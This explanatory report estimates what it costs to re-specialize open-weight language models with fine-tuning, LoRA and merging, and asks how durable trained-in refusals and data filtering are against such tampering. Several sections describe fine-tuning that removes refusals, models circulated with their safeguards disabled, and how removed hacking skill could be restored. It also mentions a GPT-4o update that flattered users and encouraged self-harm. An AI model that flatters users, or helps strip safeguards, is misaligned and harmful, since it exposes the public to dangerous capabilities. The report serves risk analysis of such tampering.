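# The falling cost of re-specializing open-weight AI models and how long their safeguards last

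## Open weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train such a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, and a few also keep dangerous material out of the training data. Anyone who downloads the model can then train it further, to adapt it to a new language or field or to stop it from refusing any request. How long will a released model's safeguards remain effective if changing the model keeps getting cheaper?

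An open-weight model is released with its weights, while an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can rebuild or study it (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). Few prominent releases go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable ones and found none that included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open source. The weights are enough for someone who wants to alter a model. Without that description, though, outsiders can test what a model knows but cannot inspect what its developer left out.

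### Where abilities and refusals come from

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its weights, also called parameters, are the billions or trillions of numbers it uses to predict the next token from the ones before it. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and each error shifts the weights a little. Models learn most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026).

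After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, and it has no particular tendency to refuse them. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example conversations, then let it attempt tasks and shift the weights towards whatever scored well (reinforcement learning). During post-training, they also pair harmful requests with refusals, or reward refusals, until the model declines such requests in general. Whatever the model learned in pretraining about the subjects of those requests stays in the weights.

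Post-training can substantially change what a model can do. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training across hundreds of domains. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3.1 Pro came three months after K3 and involved no new pretraining run. Re-specialization is further training or editing that changes a released model this much. Moonshot did it with a large laboratory's budget, and how much an outsider can do with a small one depends first of all on the method.

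### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In each training step, the program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired text, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the gap. The cost depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens processed.

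Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. The optimizer, the part of the program that makes these updates, stores extra values for each weight it trains. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) estimates that this brings the memory needed to about three times what it takes just to load the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of that extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

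The idea came from a guess about what fine-tuning does. Earlier work had found that a pretrained model can learn a new task even when training may move its weights only within a small subspace of all the possible settings. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, supposed that the change fine-tuning makes to any one matrix of weights is correspondingly simple, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. In place of the original matrix W, the adapted model uses

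W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and whoever does the training picks it, far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two add together, but training touches only the entries of B and A. (Most versions also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor, which changes nothing in the count below.)

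Training W directly adjusts d × k numbers, while training B and A adjusts r × (d + k). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, both ordinary choices, full training adjusts 16,777,216 numbers and LoRA adjusts 65,536, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. Doubling the rank doubles LoRA's count, and as the rank grows the method approaches full fine-tuning. After training, the holder can permanently add BA into W, as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes, which leaves a model with its original size and speed.

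LoRA reduces the number of parameters that need training, but the whole model still has to fit in memory and process every example, which is difficult with the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, has 753 billion, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, many times what a single graphics card holds. This is an obstacle for a person working at home, but a smaller one than it seems, because smaller models are not far behind. In September 2026, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's general index, and the best that fits on one graphics card scored twenty-three points below, according to Mozilla.

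### Three kinds of safeguard

Developers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the company's own service, rely heavily on filters, separate programs that screen what users send and what the model sends back. A developer can publish filters along with open weights, and a company that hosts the model for others may well run them. But someone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave the filters off, which leaves only the safeguards built into the weights. For this reason, Casper and colleagues exclude filters from their list of technical safeguards specific to open models.

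Trained-in refusal is the most common of these safeguards. It is spread through the same weights that produce the model's other behaviour, so someone who holds the model cannot simply switch it off as they could a filter. But fine-tuning can reverse the post-training that created the refusal, and the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. This can also happen by accident. Researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning on harmless material brings out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. Tampering therefore covers any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards, intentionally or not.

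The remaining option is to filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, so that the model learns little about them. Someone who removed the model's refusals would then still have to collect data on the subject and train the model on it, which should cost more than removing the refusals alone. Casper and colleagues consider the evidence so far favourable when developers filter out a whole scientific or engineering domain, and unfavourable when they filter for something simpler, such as toxicity. They leave open how well filtering can limit skills useful for both attack and defence, such as hacking.

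Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, and Constantin reports the results on its exploit test. A version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of the tasks, against 81% for the released version. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and on these figures it succeeded, because attackers could already download DeepSeek's rival model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. But the removal is a weak safeguard. It lowered the score by 9.5 points, while the rest of the new training added almost 48 over K3, and anyone who fine-tuned the released model on hacking material would need to regain only those 9.5 points to match the version Moonshot held back. K3.1 Pro also inherits K3's pretraining, so the removal presumably affected only the later stage of training, after the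 model had acquired most of its knowledge.

### The developer acts once

The developer of an open-weight model must choose all the model's safeguards before release, without knowing who will attack them, by what method, or with how much money. Anyone who has the weights can then attack a private copy as many times as they like, decide how much to spend, and wait for better methods and hardware.

Given that ordering, no safeguard can be expected to last forever. Casper and colleagues state that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that tamper-resistant designs can at most make this onerous. The useful measures are therefore matters of degree. Removal cost is the data, compute, labour and money needed to defeat a safeguard while keeping the model capable. Durability is how much tampering a safeguard withstands before it fails. A safeguard protects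 people for as long as its removal cost exceeds what those who want it gone are able and willing to commit.

That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because only one person has to remove the safeguards. A modified model is as easy to copy as the original, and thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. A developer judging whether a safeguard will hold should therefore consider the most skilled person who might publish a modified model, since the typical misuser can download that model without doing any training.

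Closed models can be tampered with too, and several of the published attacks used the fine-tuning services that companies sell to their customers. But these companies can check who their customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and change their filters quickly. An open-weight developer can do none of this for copies running on other people's machines. The spread of Chinese open-weight models has made this a diplomatic issue. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, takes their growing popularity as a sign of how little safeguards under a developer's control can cover.

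A developer also cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI gave up that option when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. A developer can delay this loss of control by giving limited access before releasing the weights.

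### Why people adapt open models, and which ones lead

People want open-weight models for the same freedom that makes them hard to govern. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) reports that businesses adopt them for lower cost, data privacy and control over the system. Mozilla describes users whom commercial services hardly reach: a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Safety researchers also benefit because they can study the internals of a model such as DeepSeek-R1 without asking its maker.

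Much of this use involves changing the model. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*. A safeguard that made the weights resist all further training would defeat much of the purpose of publishing them, so safeguards need to resist harmful changes while keeping harmless ones easy.

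As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November. The strongest from the United States is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and Ergo was 175. Below them are many others, including DeepSeek's V4 models, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. Alibaba released that version in August, the first time it had opened the weights of a top-tier model (吕, 2026, *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道*).

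Raschka's figures do not show open models getting closer to closed ones year by year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. These lags are still well below the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues took from earlier estimates. Developers and regulators should expect anything a closed model can do today to be possible with downloadable weights within about half a year, with only the safeguards that the open model's maker built into them.

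## How to count the cost of changing a model

Before a model is released, anyone can estimate what it would cost to change its weights. The same calculation applies to teaching the model Welsh and to training it to stop refusing requests.

The estimator first specifies the behaviour the change should produce and the abilities the model must keep, and sets a test and a pass mark for each. The abilities are easy to overlook, but a model can learn the new behaviour and get worse at everything else. If the estimator doesn't check for this, the estimate will be too low, because it will be the cost of making a model nobody would want to use.

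Then comes the data. The number of examples, times their average length, times the number of passes that training makes over them, gives the number of tokens, D. The tokens and the size of the model determine the compute. The size of the model and the training method determine the memory, and so which hardware will do. That leaves the price of obtaining the examples, the hours of skilled people, and the runs that fail. Altogether,

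cost = data + labour + runs × (operations ÷ speed) × rental price

Here "operations" means the arithmetic in one run, "speed" means how much of that arithmetic the hardware does in an hour, and "runs" includes failed runs. Only the compute term has a formula, and for small changes it is often the smallest of the three cost terms.

### Operations per token

When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through N weights costs about 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the model and needs two more rounds of the same size. One carries the error back to the earlier layers, and the other works out how each weight should change. Full training therefore takes about

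6ND operations

With LoRA, the program never has to work out how the frozen weights should change. It still has to carry the error back through them, because the small matrices it is training sit in layers throughout the model. Two rounds of the three remain, and LoRA takes about

4ND operations

*LoRA Without Regret* gives the exact ratio. It comes from Thinking Machines Lab, the American company that runs the fine-tuning service Tinker. For a square matrix with d rows, full training needs 3d² multiply-and-add pairs per token, and LoRA at rank r needs 2d² + 6dr. With 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, the 6dr term adds only 0.6% to the 2d² term. Both formulas omit the operations that compare each token with earlier ones, and these can matter for long texts.

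So LoRA saves only a third of the compute, and its larger saving is in memory. Full training has to store each weight, the correction for it, and two running averages kept by the usual optimizer. Thinking Machines Lab notes that software often stores these extra values at higher precision than the weights. With two bytes for the weight and four for each of the other three values, full training needs 14 bytes per parameter, seven times as much as the weights alone. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* gives a threefold estimate, presumably because it assumes leaner storage. LoRA needs little more hardware than running the model does.

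Most of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Their layers hold many alternative blocks of weights, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formulas counts only the active parameters, which are the ones each token uses, but all the parameters must be held in memory.

### A worked example

Suppose a university wants to teach an 8-billion-parameter model a new language from 10 billion tokens of text, training every weight. That takes 6 × 8 billion × 10 billion, or 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100, a widely rented Nvidia data-centre GPU, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak, so the job would take 333 GPU-hours. It would also need 14 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 gigabytes in total. A single H100 has only 80, so the university would have to rent several, and eight would finish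 the job in under two days.

In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would cost $913 at the transaction rate and $1,177 at the advertised rate.

The university then wants the model to follow instructions in the new language. It collects 10,000 examples averaging 400 tokens and trains on them twice with LoRA, for a total of 8 million tokens. This takes 4 × 8 billion × 8 million, or 2.56 × 10¹⁷, operations. One H100 finishes in about 11 minutes, which costs 49 cents at the transaction price.

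Using LoRA for the language training as well would save a third of the compute, but the added matrices are probably too small. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work showing that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorizing ordinary text takes about 1 bit per token. At rank 256 across all layers, LoRA adds about 0.7 billion parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, enough to store 1.4 billion bits. The language data could contain up to 10 billion bits. The instruction data contains at most 8 million bits, which fits easily even at rank 8. These data figures are upper limits, since learning a language does not require memorizing every sentence. LoRA also keeps learning after it runs out of room, though it learns less from each further step.

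The assumed speed can be checked against practice. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives 14 million tokens an hour as a conservative rate for LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model with an A100, the H100's predecessor. By the 4ND formula, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, again some 40% of the card's peak. Badly tuned software might run at half that speed, which would double the cost.

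Doubling 49 cents matters little compared with the cost of labour. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, one engineer's working day costs $800, nearly as much as the language run and more than 1,600 times the LoRA run. Failed runs cost more in the engineer's time than in GPU hours. Huynh mentions a published tutorial in which fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 7,244 examples took about three hours and cost roughly $25 in credit, including failed attempts.

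### When memory becomes the main hurdle

The balance between compute and memory changes with a very large model. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). It needs about 5 times as much compute per token as the 8-billion-parameter model, but its weights take up about 122 times as much memory.

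Training Inkling with LoRA on the same 8 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would be 55 minutes of H100 time, or $2.50, if the model fitted on an H100. At 16 bits per parameter it needs 2 terabytes of memory, far more than an H100 holds. Running it takes eight B300s, Nvidia's newer and larger cards, or sixteen H200s spread over linked servers, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), and training needs somewhat more memory. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that a B300 cost $10.85 an hour in late November, so eight cost $87 an hour. Full training at 14 bytes per parameter would fill 13.7 terabytes, which requires at least 48 B300s, at $521 an hour in total.

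| | 8B model, full training | 8B model, LoRA | Inkling, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 billion | 8 million | 8 million |
| Operations | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.56 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100-hours of compute | 333 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Compute at $2.74 an hour | $913 | $0.49 | $2.50 |
| Minimum memory | 112 GB | 16 GB | 2 TB |

A small business or a determined hobbyist can afford even $87 an hour. It is harder to find eight linked high-end cards for a short rental, and someone who can split a model across them and restart the job when a machine fails. A total in dollars doesn't show these difficulties, so an estimate for a large model should list the smallest workable cluster separately from the compute cost.

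Memory needs can also fall quickly. Compressing Inkling to about four bits per parameter reduces it to 600 gigabytes, which takes four B300s. Fifteen days after Inkling came out, Thinking Machines Lab released a model with 276 billion parameters and comparable performance (*Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026). When compressed, that model runs on a single B300.

### GPU rental prices

These figures hold for late 2026. Five factors change them over time: GPU rental prices, training efficiency, hosted fine-tuning services, stronger base models, and data and code written by AI. Rental prices rose in 2026, while the other four factors mostly lowered costs.

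The rise ended a long decline. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes an index of hourly H100 prices, weighted towards the biggest cloud companies. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that the index fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, and was almost unchanged at $2.80 in March 2026. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contract prices rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At those two contract rates, the 333-hour language run costs $567 and $783.

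The index can stay flat while contract prices rise because providers seldom change their on-demand prices. When demand surges, the cards sell out instead. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, and about half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for a 64-card cluster had nothing left. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to AI agents, image and video generation, growing use of open-weight models, and a jump in memory-chip prices that slowed the building of new servers. AI laboratories also kept renewing their old H100 contracts, so few cards came back onto the market.

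List prices had followed by autumn. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found that between August and October Amazon's prepaid rate rose from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour and the cloud provider Runpod's rate rose from $3.29 to $3.99. Prices have risen most for the newest cards. The median on-demand price for GPUs launched since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Some of that increase reflects more powerful cards joining the newest group. Still, the higher prices mainly affect people altering the largest models, who need the memory of the latest hardware. A LoRA run on an 8-billion-parameter model would still cost under two dollars if rents tripled.

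### Training efficiency

LoRA's one-third saving matters only if the results are as good. Thinking Machines Lab compared it with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, at ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium datasets, the two methods learned equally well from each example when LoRA was applied to all the layers. People had often applied it only to the attention layers, which did worse even with the same number of trainable parameters. Huynh reports that a team at Hugging Face has since reproduced the main result.

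In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, because the model learns so little from each attempt. It may write thousands of tokens and get back one score, worth about 1 bit. In one of the company's experiments, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied about 320,000 bits, and rank-1 LoRA on that model has 3 million parameters, enough to store that information. Reinforcement learning is still not cheap at a low rank, because the model has to generate all of those attempts, which can cost more than the training itself.

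Published findings like these also reduce failed runs. People used to find the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, by trial and error for every new model. Thinking Machines Lab found that, across 14 models, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a newcomer can start close to the right value.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that models trained by the two methods can score equally on the trained task even though their weights differ markedly in structure. Anyone who switches to LoRA, the cheaper method, should therefore retest the abilities the model must keep.

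### Hosted fine-tuning

Until recently, post-training meant hiring an infrastructure team, finding GPUs, setting up software and debugging failed runs, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). The company's Tinker service, launched in October 2025, runs the hardware and recovers from failures, while customers write the training procedure and supply the data. In December 2025 the company dropped the waiting list and added the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*.

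Tinker is cheap for large models because it only offers LoRA. Many customers can share one copy of the original weights in memory while each trains a small addition, so nobody has to rent a whole cluster. Tinker charges by the token, at rates that rise with the number of active parameters. Huynh lists rates from mid-July 2026 of $0.44 per million training tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B and $4.84 for Kimi K2.6, another very large model. Forkast, a trade publication, reports a rate of $1.73 for Inkling-Small. The 8 million tokens of the worked example would cost $3.52 on Qwen3-8B, $14 on Inkling-Small and $39 on Kimi K2.6. New customers also get $150 of free credit.

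In July, Tinker raised most training prices by about 10% and the price of generating text by about 50%, citing the cost of compute. By October it was lowering prices as its software became more efficient, so the July figures may now be a little high.

For small models, renting a GPU can be cheaper than using Tinker. Huynh estimates that LoRA on a rented A100 costs $0.09 per million tokens, compared with $0.40 on Tinker before the July increase, and that renting is cheaper once the GPU is busy more than 40% to 50% of the time. Huynh writes for Beam, a company that rents out GPUs, and the comparison leaves out the labour of running them.

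Tinker cannot do full training, so it can't be used for the 10-billion-token language run. A host can also refuse customers, as the seller of a closed model can, so estimates of the cost of misuse should include the price on rented hardware.

### Stronger base models

A better starting model usually needs less training to reach a given standard. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, on an investment analysis task built from public earnings calls. After 75 steps of reinforcement learning, the model matched the performance of its predecessor, Inkling-Small, after 200 steps, and its final performance was higher, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026).

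That is 62% fewer steps, but the compute fell by less. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the new model 17 billion active parameters, and the old one had 12 billion, so training on each token takes about 1.4 times as much compute. If both models processed the same number of tokens per step, total compute fell by about 47%. Memory use rose, because the parameter count grew from 276 billion to 594 billion. The result comes from one task, chosen by the company selling the model, but it shows why a count of examples or steps can mislead when the model's size isn't also reported.

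### AI-written data and code

Training examples used to cost far more than the training itself, because people had to write them. Open-weight models now write them for very little. ModelIndex.ai's *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists providers charging $0.50 to $1.00 per million tokens of that model's output. The 10,000 examples in the worked example contain 4 million tokens, so generating them would cost $2 to $4, plus a little for the prompts. Someone who discarded nine of every ten drafts would pay $20 to $40. Large laboratories also use open models to generate training data. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that Inkling's last training phase used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5.

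Generated text is worse value when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Generating ten billion tokens in the new language would cost $5,000 to $10,000, at least five times the cost of training on them, and the quality of the text would be limited by how well the generating model handles the language. Where no model handles the subject well, the data still has to come from people, archives or experiments.

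AI agents have also begun to take over the skilled labour. At Inkling's launch, its developers asked the model to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, the test and the practice data, then ran the job on Tinker. In November, Inkling 2 Small trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. It wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own errors. The finished model's prediction error on unseen data was about 15% lower than before. 智东西 reports that the work cost $426 and took 4 hours and 17 minutes.

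At the October transaction price, $426 would rent an H100 for 155 hours. One LoRA run of 8 million tokens on a model that small takes about five minutes, so most of the money presumably went on the work around the final run, which an engineer would otherwise do. At $100 an hour, the same sum pays for about half a day of an engineer's time. Other open models can do similar work. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI agents fine-tune other models, Inkling 2 Small scored 31.9%, Kimi K3 31.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 36.8%. An estimate that prices labour only at an engineer's wage will therefore be too high for any job an agent can already finish by itself.

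## What it costs to adapt a model to a language or a field

Documented adaptations of open-weight models have cost from about $10 to about $80,000. Much of the difference depends on whether the model has to learn something new. A model that is weak in Japanese needs billions of words of it, while one that is already good at mathematics may need only a thousand examples to start reasoning at length. Prices described below as estimates are calculated with the 6ND and 4ND formulas, assuming an H100 costs $2.74 an hour. They cover only the compute for one successful run, not data, labour or failed runs.

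### Continued pretraining and vocabulary extension

Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of a model's training, using new text such as a large collection of Japanese web pages. The model learns both the language and the facts in the pages. This takes a lot of text, but no example questions or answers. It is cheaper than training from scratch because the model keeps most of what it learned from English.

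The first projects also had to deal with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Meta's original LLaMA had tokens for fewer than a thousand Chinese characters and split every other character into three or four single-byte tokens. Chinese text therefore took more computation to train on and longer to generate. Vocabulary extension adds whole characters and words as new tokens. Each new token needs its own row of numbers in the model's input and output layers, and training then adjusts those rows.

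In *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to LLaMA's vocabulary, which roughly halved the length of Chinese text in tokens. They then trained models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, or 120 gigabytes for the "Plus" versions, using up to 48 Nvidia A40 cards. They used LoRA throughout because they judged full training too expensive for most laboratories. At three bytes per Chinese character, 120 gigabytes is roughly 23 billion of the new tokens, so the 7-billion-parameter run would cost an estimated $1,200 today. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the models were competitive with some several times their size.

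*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) describes Swallow, a project at the Tokyo Institute of Technology that adapted Llama 2 to Japanese by training all of its weights. The project added 11,176 tokens to the model's vocabulary and trained on about 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese and the rest English to limit forgetting. Average scores on Japanese tasks rose by about 7 points at all three model sizes. English scores fell by 5.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.3 at 70 billion. Training cost an estimated $8,000 for the smallest model and $80,000 for the largest.

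Scores were still rising at 100 billion tokens, but the first 20 billion brought the largest improvement, so someone willing to accept a smaller gain could have stopped there at a fifth of the cost. Vocabulary extension cut the number of tokens in the Japanese corpus by 56% and left most scores about the same, but summarization got 5% to 15% worse. Vocabulary extension therefore mainly saves compute, and it is less necessary for newer models with broader vocabularies.

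Better base models can still lose other abilities when they are adapted. *JOR-Bench* (2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Swallow models built on it, using business planning problems that require mathematics. At 32 billion parameters, the Swallow model averaged 13.7 points below plain Qwen3 on problems in English and 7.4 points below on the same problems in Japanese, though it scored 25.6 points higher on one difficult dataset in Japanese. Testing only for fluent Japanese would not have revealed these differences.

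An adaptation also doesn't last long, because developers have to pay for the work again each time they move to a stronger base model. The Swallow team has since made Japanese versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, according to *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026).

### Adding reasoning by merging two models

The Thai company SCB 10X began similarly, using continued pretraining to make a 7-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-3.5 in Thai (Pipatanakul, Jirabovonvisut and colleagues, 2023, *Typhoon*). By early 2025 the company had a 70-billion-parameter model, Typhoon 2, that wrote good Thai but reasoned poorly, solving 10% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's answers) solved 63.3% but responded in acceptable Thai only 19% of the time.

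Both models descended from Meta's Llama 3 family. Models with a shared ancestor tend to keep corresponding weights in corresponding roles, so it can work to combine them by weighted averaging. For each matrix of weights,

W(merged) = α × W(reasoning model) + (1 − α) × W(Thai model)

This method, called model merging, takes no training, and α can differ from layer to layer. SCB 10X chose a version called DARE, which also discards a random part of each model's changes from the common ancestor and scales up the rest to reduce interference between the two models.

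In *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the Thai model with LoRA on 17,000 reasoning examples, plus Thai translations of 2,000 of them, then merged it with the reasoning model. With α at 0.75 in every layer, the merged model reasoned well but gave acceptable Thai only 59.8% of the time. They suspected that the later layers matter most for fluent output, so they lowered α gradually to 0.125 over the last third of the model. Language accuracy rose to 87.6%, and the model solved 46.6% of the AIME problems. Compared with the original Thai model, its score on MATH-500, an easier set, rose from 66.2% to 90.0%, but it lost about 11 points of language accuracy and 6 points on following English instructions.

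Each training run used four H100s for up to 15 hours, which costs up to $120 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes the cost of the two parent models, which were funded separately. The reasoning parent alone had been trained on 800,000 examples. Merging is cheap when someone has already released a model that has the missing skill and descends from the same base model. It can also fail in ways that benchmarks miss. *Typhoon 2* (2024) describes merged models that mixed languages or produced gibberish, so the developers read the answers as well as scoring them.

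A year later the same company started from ThaiLLM-8B, a Qwen3 model that had already had continued pretraining on 64 billion tokens of Thai. In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) turned it into an assistant by training it on 340,000 example conversations, then on a larger model's token-by-token grades of its answers. This took about two days on eight H100s, at an estimated cost of $1,050. The earlier continued pretraining would cost an estimated $5,800.

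The Thai assistant averaged 71.2 on tests written in Thai, compared with 66.7 for Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B assistant. But it scored lower on English MATH-500, with 71.6 against 81.2, and on a programming test, with 33.5 against 63.4. Much of that gap may reflect Alibaba's far larger post-training effort, which the Thai model didn't benefit from because it was built from the base model.

### The cheapest language adaptations of 2026

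The lowest price for a broad language adaptation in 2026 is under $50 per model, including the cost of generating the training data. In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) at the University of Edinburgh made models at that price for 54 less-resourced languages, including Māori, Welsh and Tajik. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to generate questions in the target language, answer them, and translate 15,000 English conversations. They then trained Granite 4 Micro, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters, on the results for one pass.

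Averaged over the 54 languages, scores rose 9.9 points on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test, and 8.8 points on sorting texts by topic. Translation into each language improved by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. General-knowledge scores rose only 1.9 points. This pattern makes sense for a small model trained on another model's writing, because the training gave it much more practice with the language than new facts. The tests did not cover English knowledge or mathematics, where forgetting would show.

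Larger training sets gave much better results. In 14 languages, Devine and colleagues also trained versions on an average of 6.5 million tokens each. With all the data types included, these smaller sets raised the Belebele score only from 41.8 to 42.4 and made translation into the language slightly worse. The full sets, of 23 to 77 million tokens, raised the score to 48.8. Training on even the largest set takes about one H100-hour by the 6ND formula, so most of the $50 paid for generating text.

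Small adapters are even quicker to train. *COMPASS* (2026) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each language in 45 to 105 minutes, depending on the model, and each adapter takes up only 40 megabytes. But a small laboratory in Tajikistan found that an adapter can improve a model's writing in a language without improving its comprehension much.

Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B*, started in 2025 by training small LoRA adapters on news and books, with at most about 21 million tokens per pass. All of the models wrote Tajik, which the team took as success. When they tested the models properly in October 2026, they found that the adapters had made Tajik text easier to predict at every size but had not improved comprehension in any model large enough for it to be measured. In the 4-billion-parameter model, comprehension had fallen by 3.7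 points.

Continued pretraining with four passes over 375 million tokens of Tajik raised the 8-billion-parameter model's Belebele score from 57.9 to 67.8. The compute cost an estimated $91, and the model's English knowledge barely changed. A further round of training on 1.2 million Tajik conversations brought the score to 69.3. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the same pretraining corpus named Dushanbe, the Tajik capital, as the capital of Japan, and its comprehension did not measurably improve.

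These runs also differed in adapter size and other settings, so the extra text may not be the whole explanation. For instance, the first adapters changed only the attention layers, which Thinking Machines Lab found makes LoRA learn worse. Still, an estimate for a language should be based on hundreds of millions of tokens until a comprehension test shows that fewer are enough.

A team can also train its own model from scratch. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *Agaram 2.5B*, trained two Tamil models this way for about $13,900. They also used LoRA to adapt Google's Gemma 4 E4B to Tamil with 144,076 conversations on one desktop machine. The adapted Gemma gave usable replies to 34 of 50 everyday prompts, compared with 23 for the original Gemma and 25 for their own model. But its score for translation into Tamil fell from 49.3 to 40.2, while their own model scored 56.9. They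 suspect that their early conversation data gave translation too little weight, because one of their own models had the same problem.

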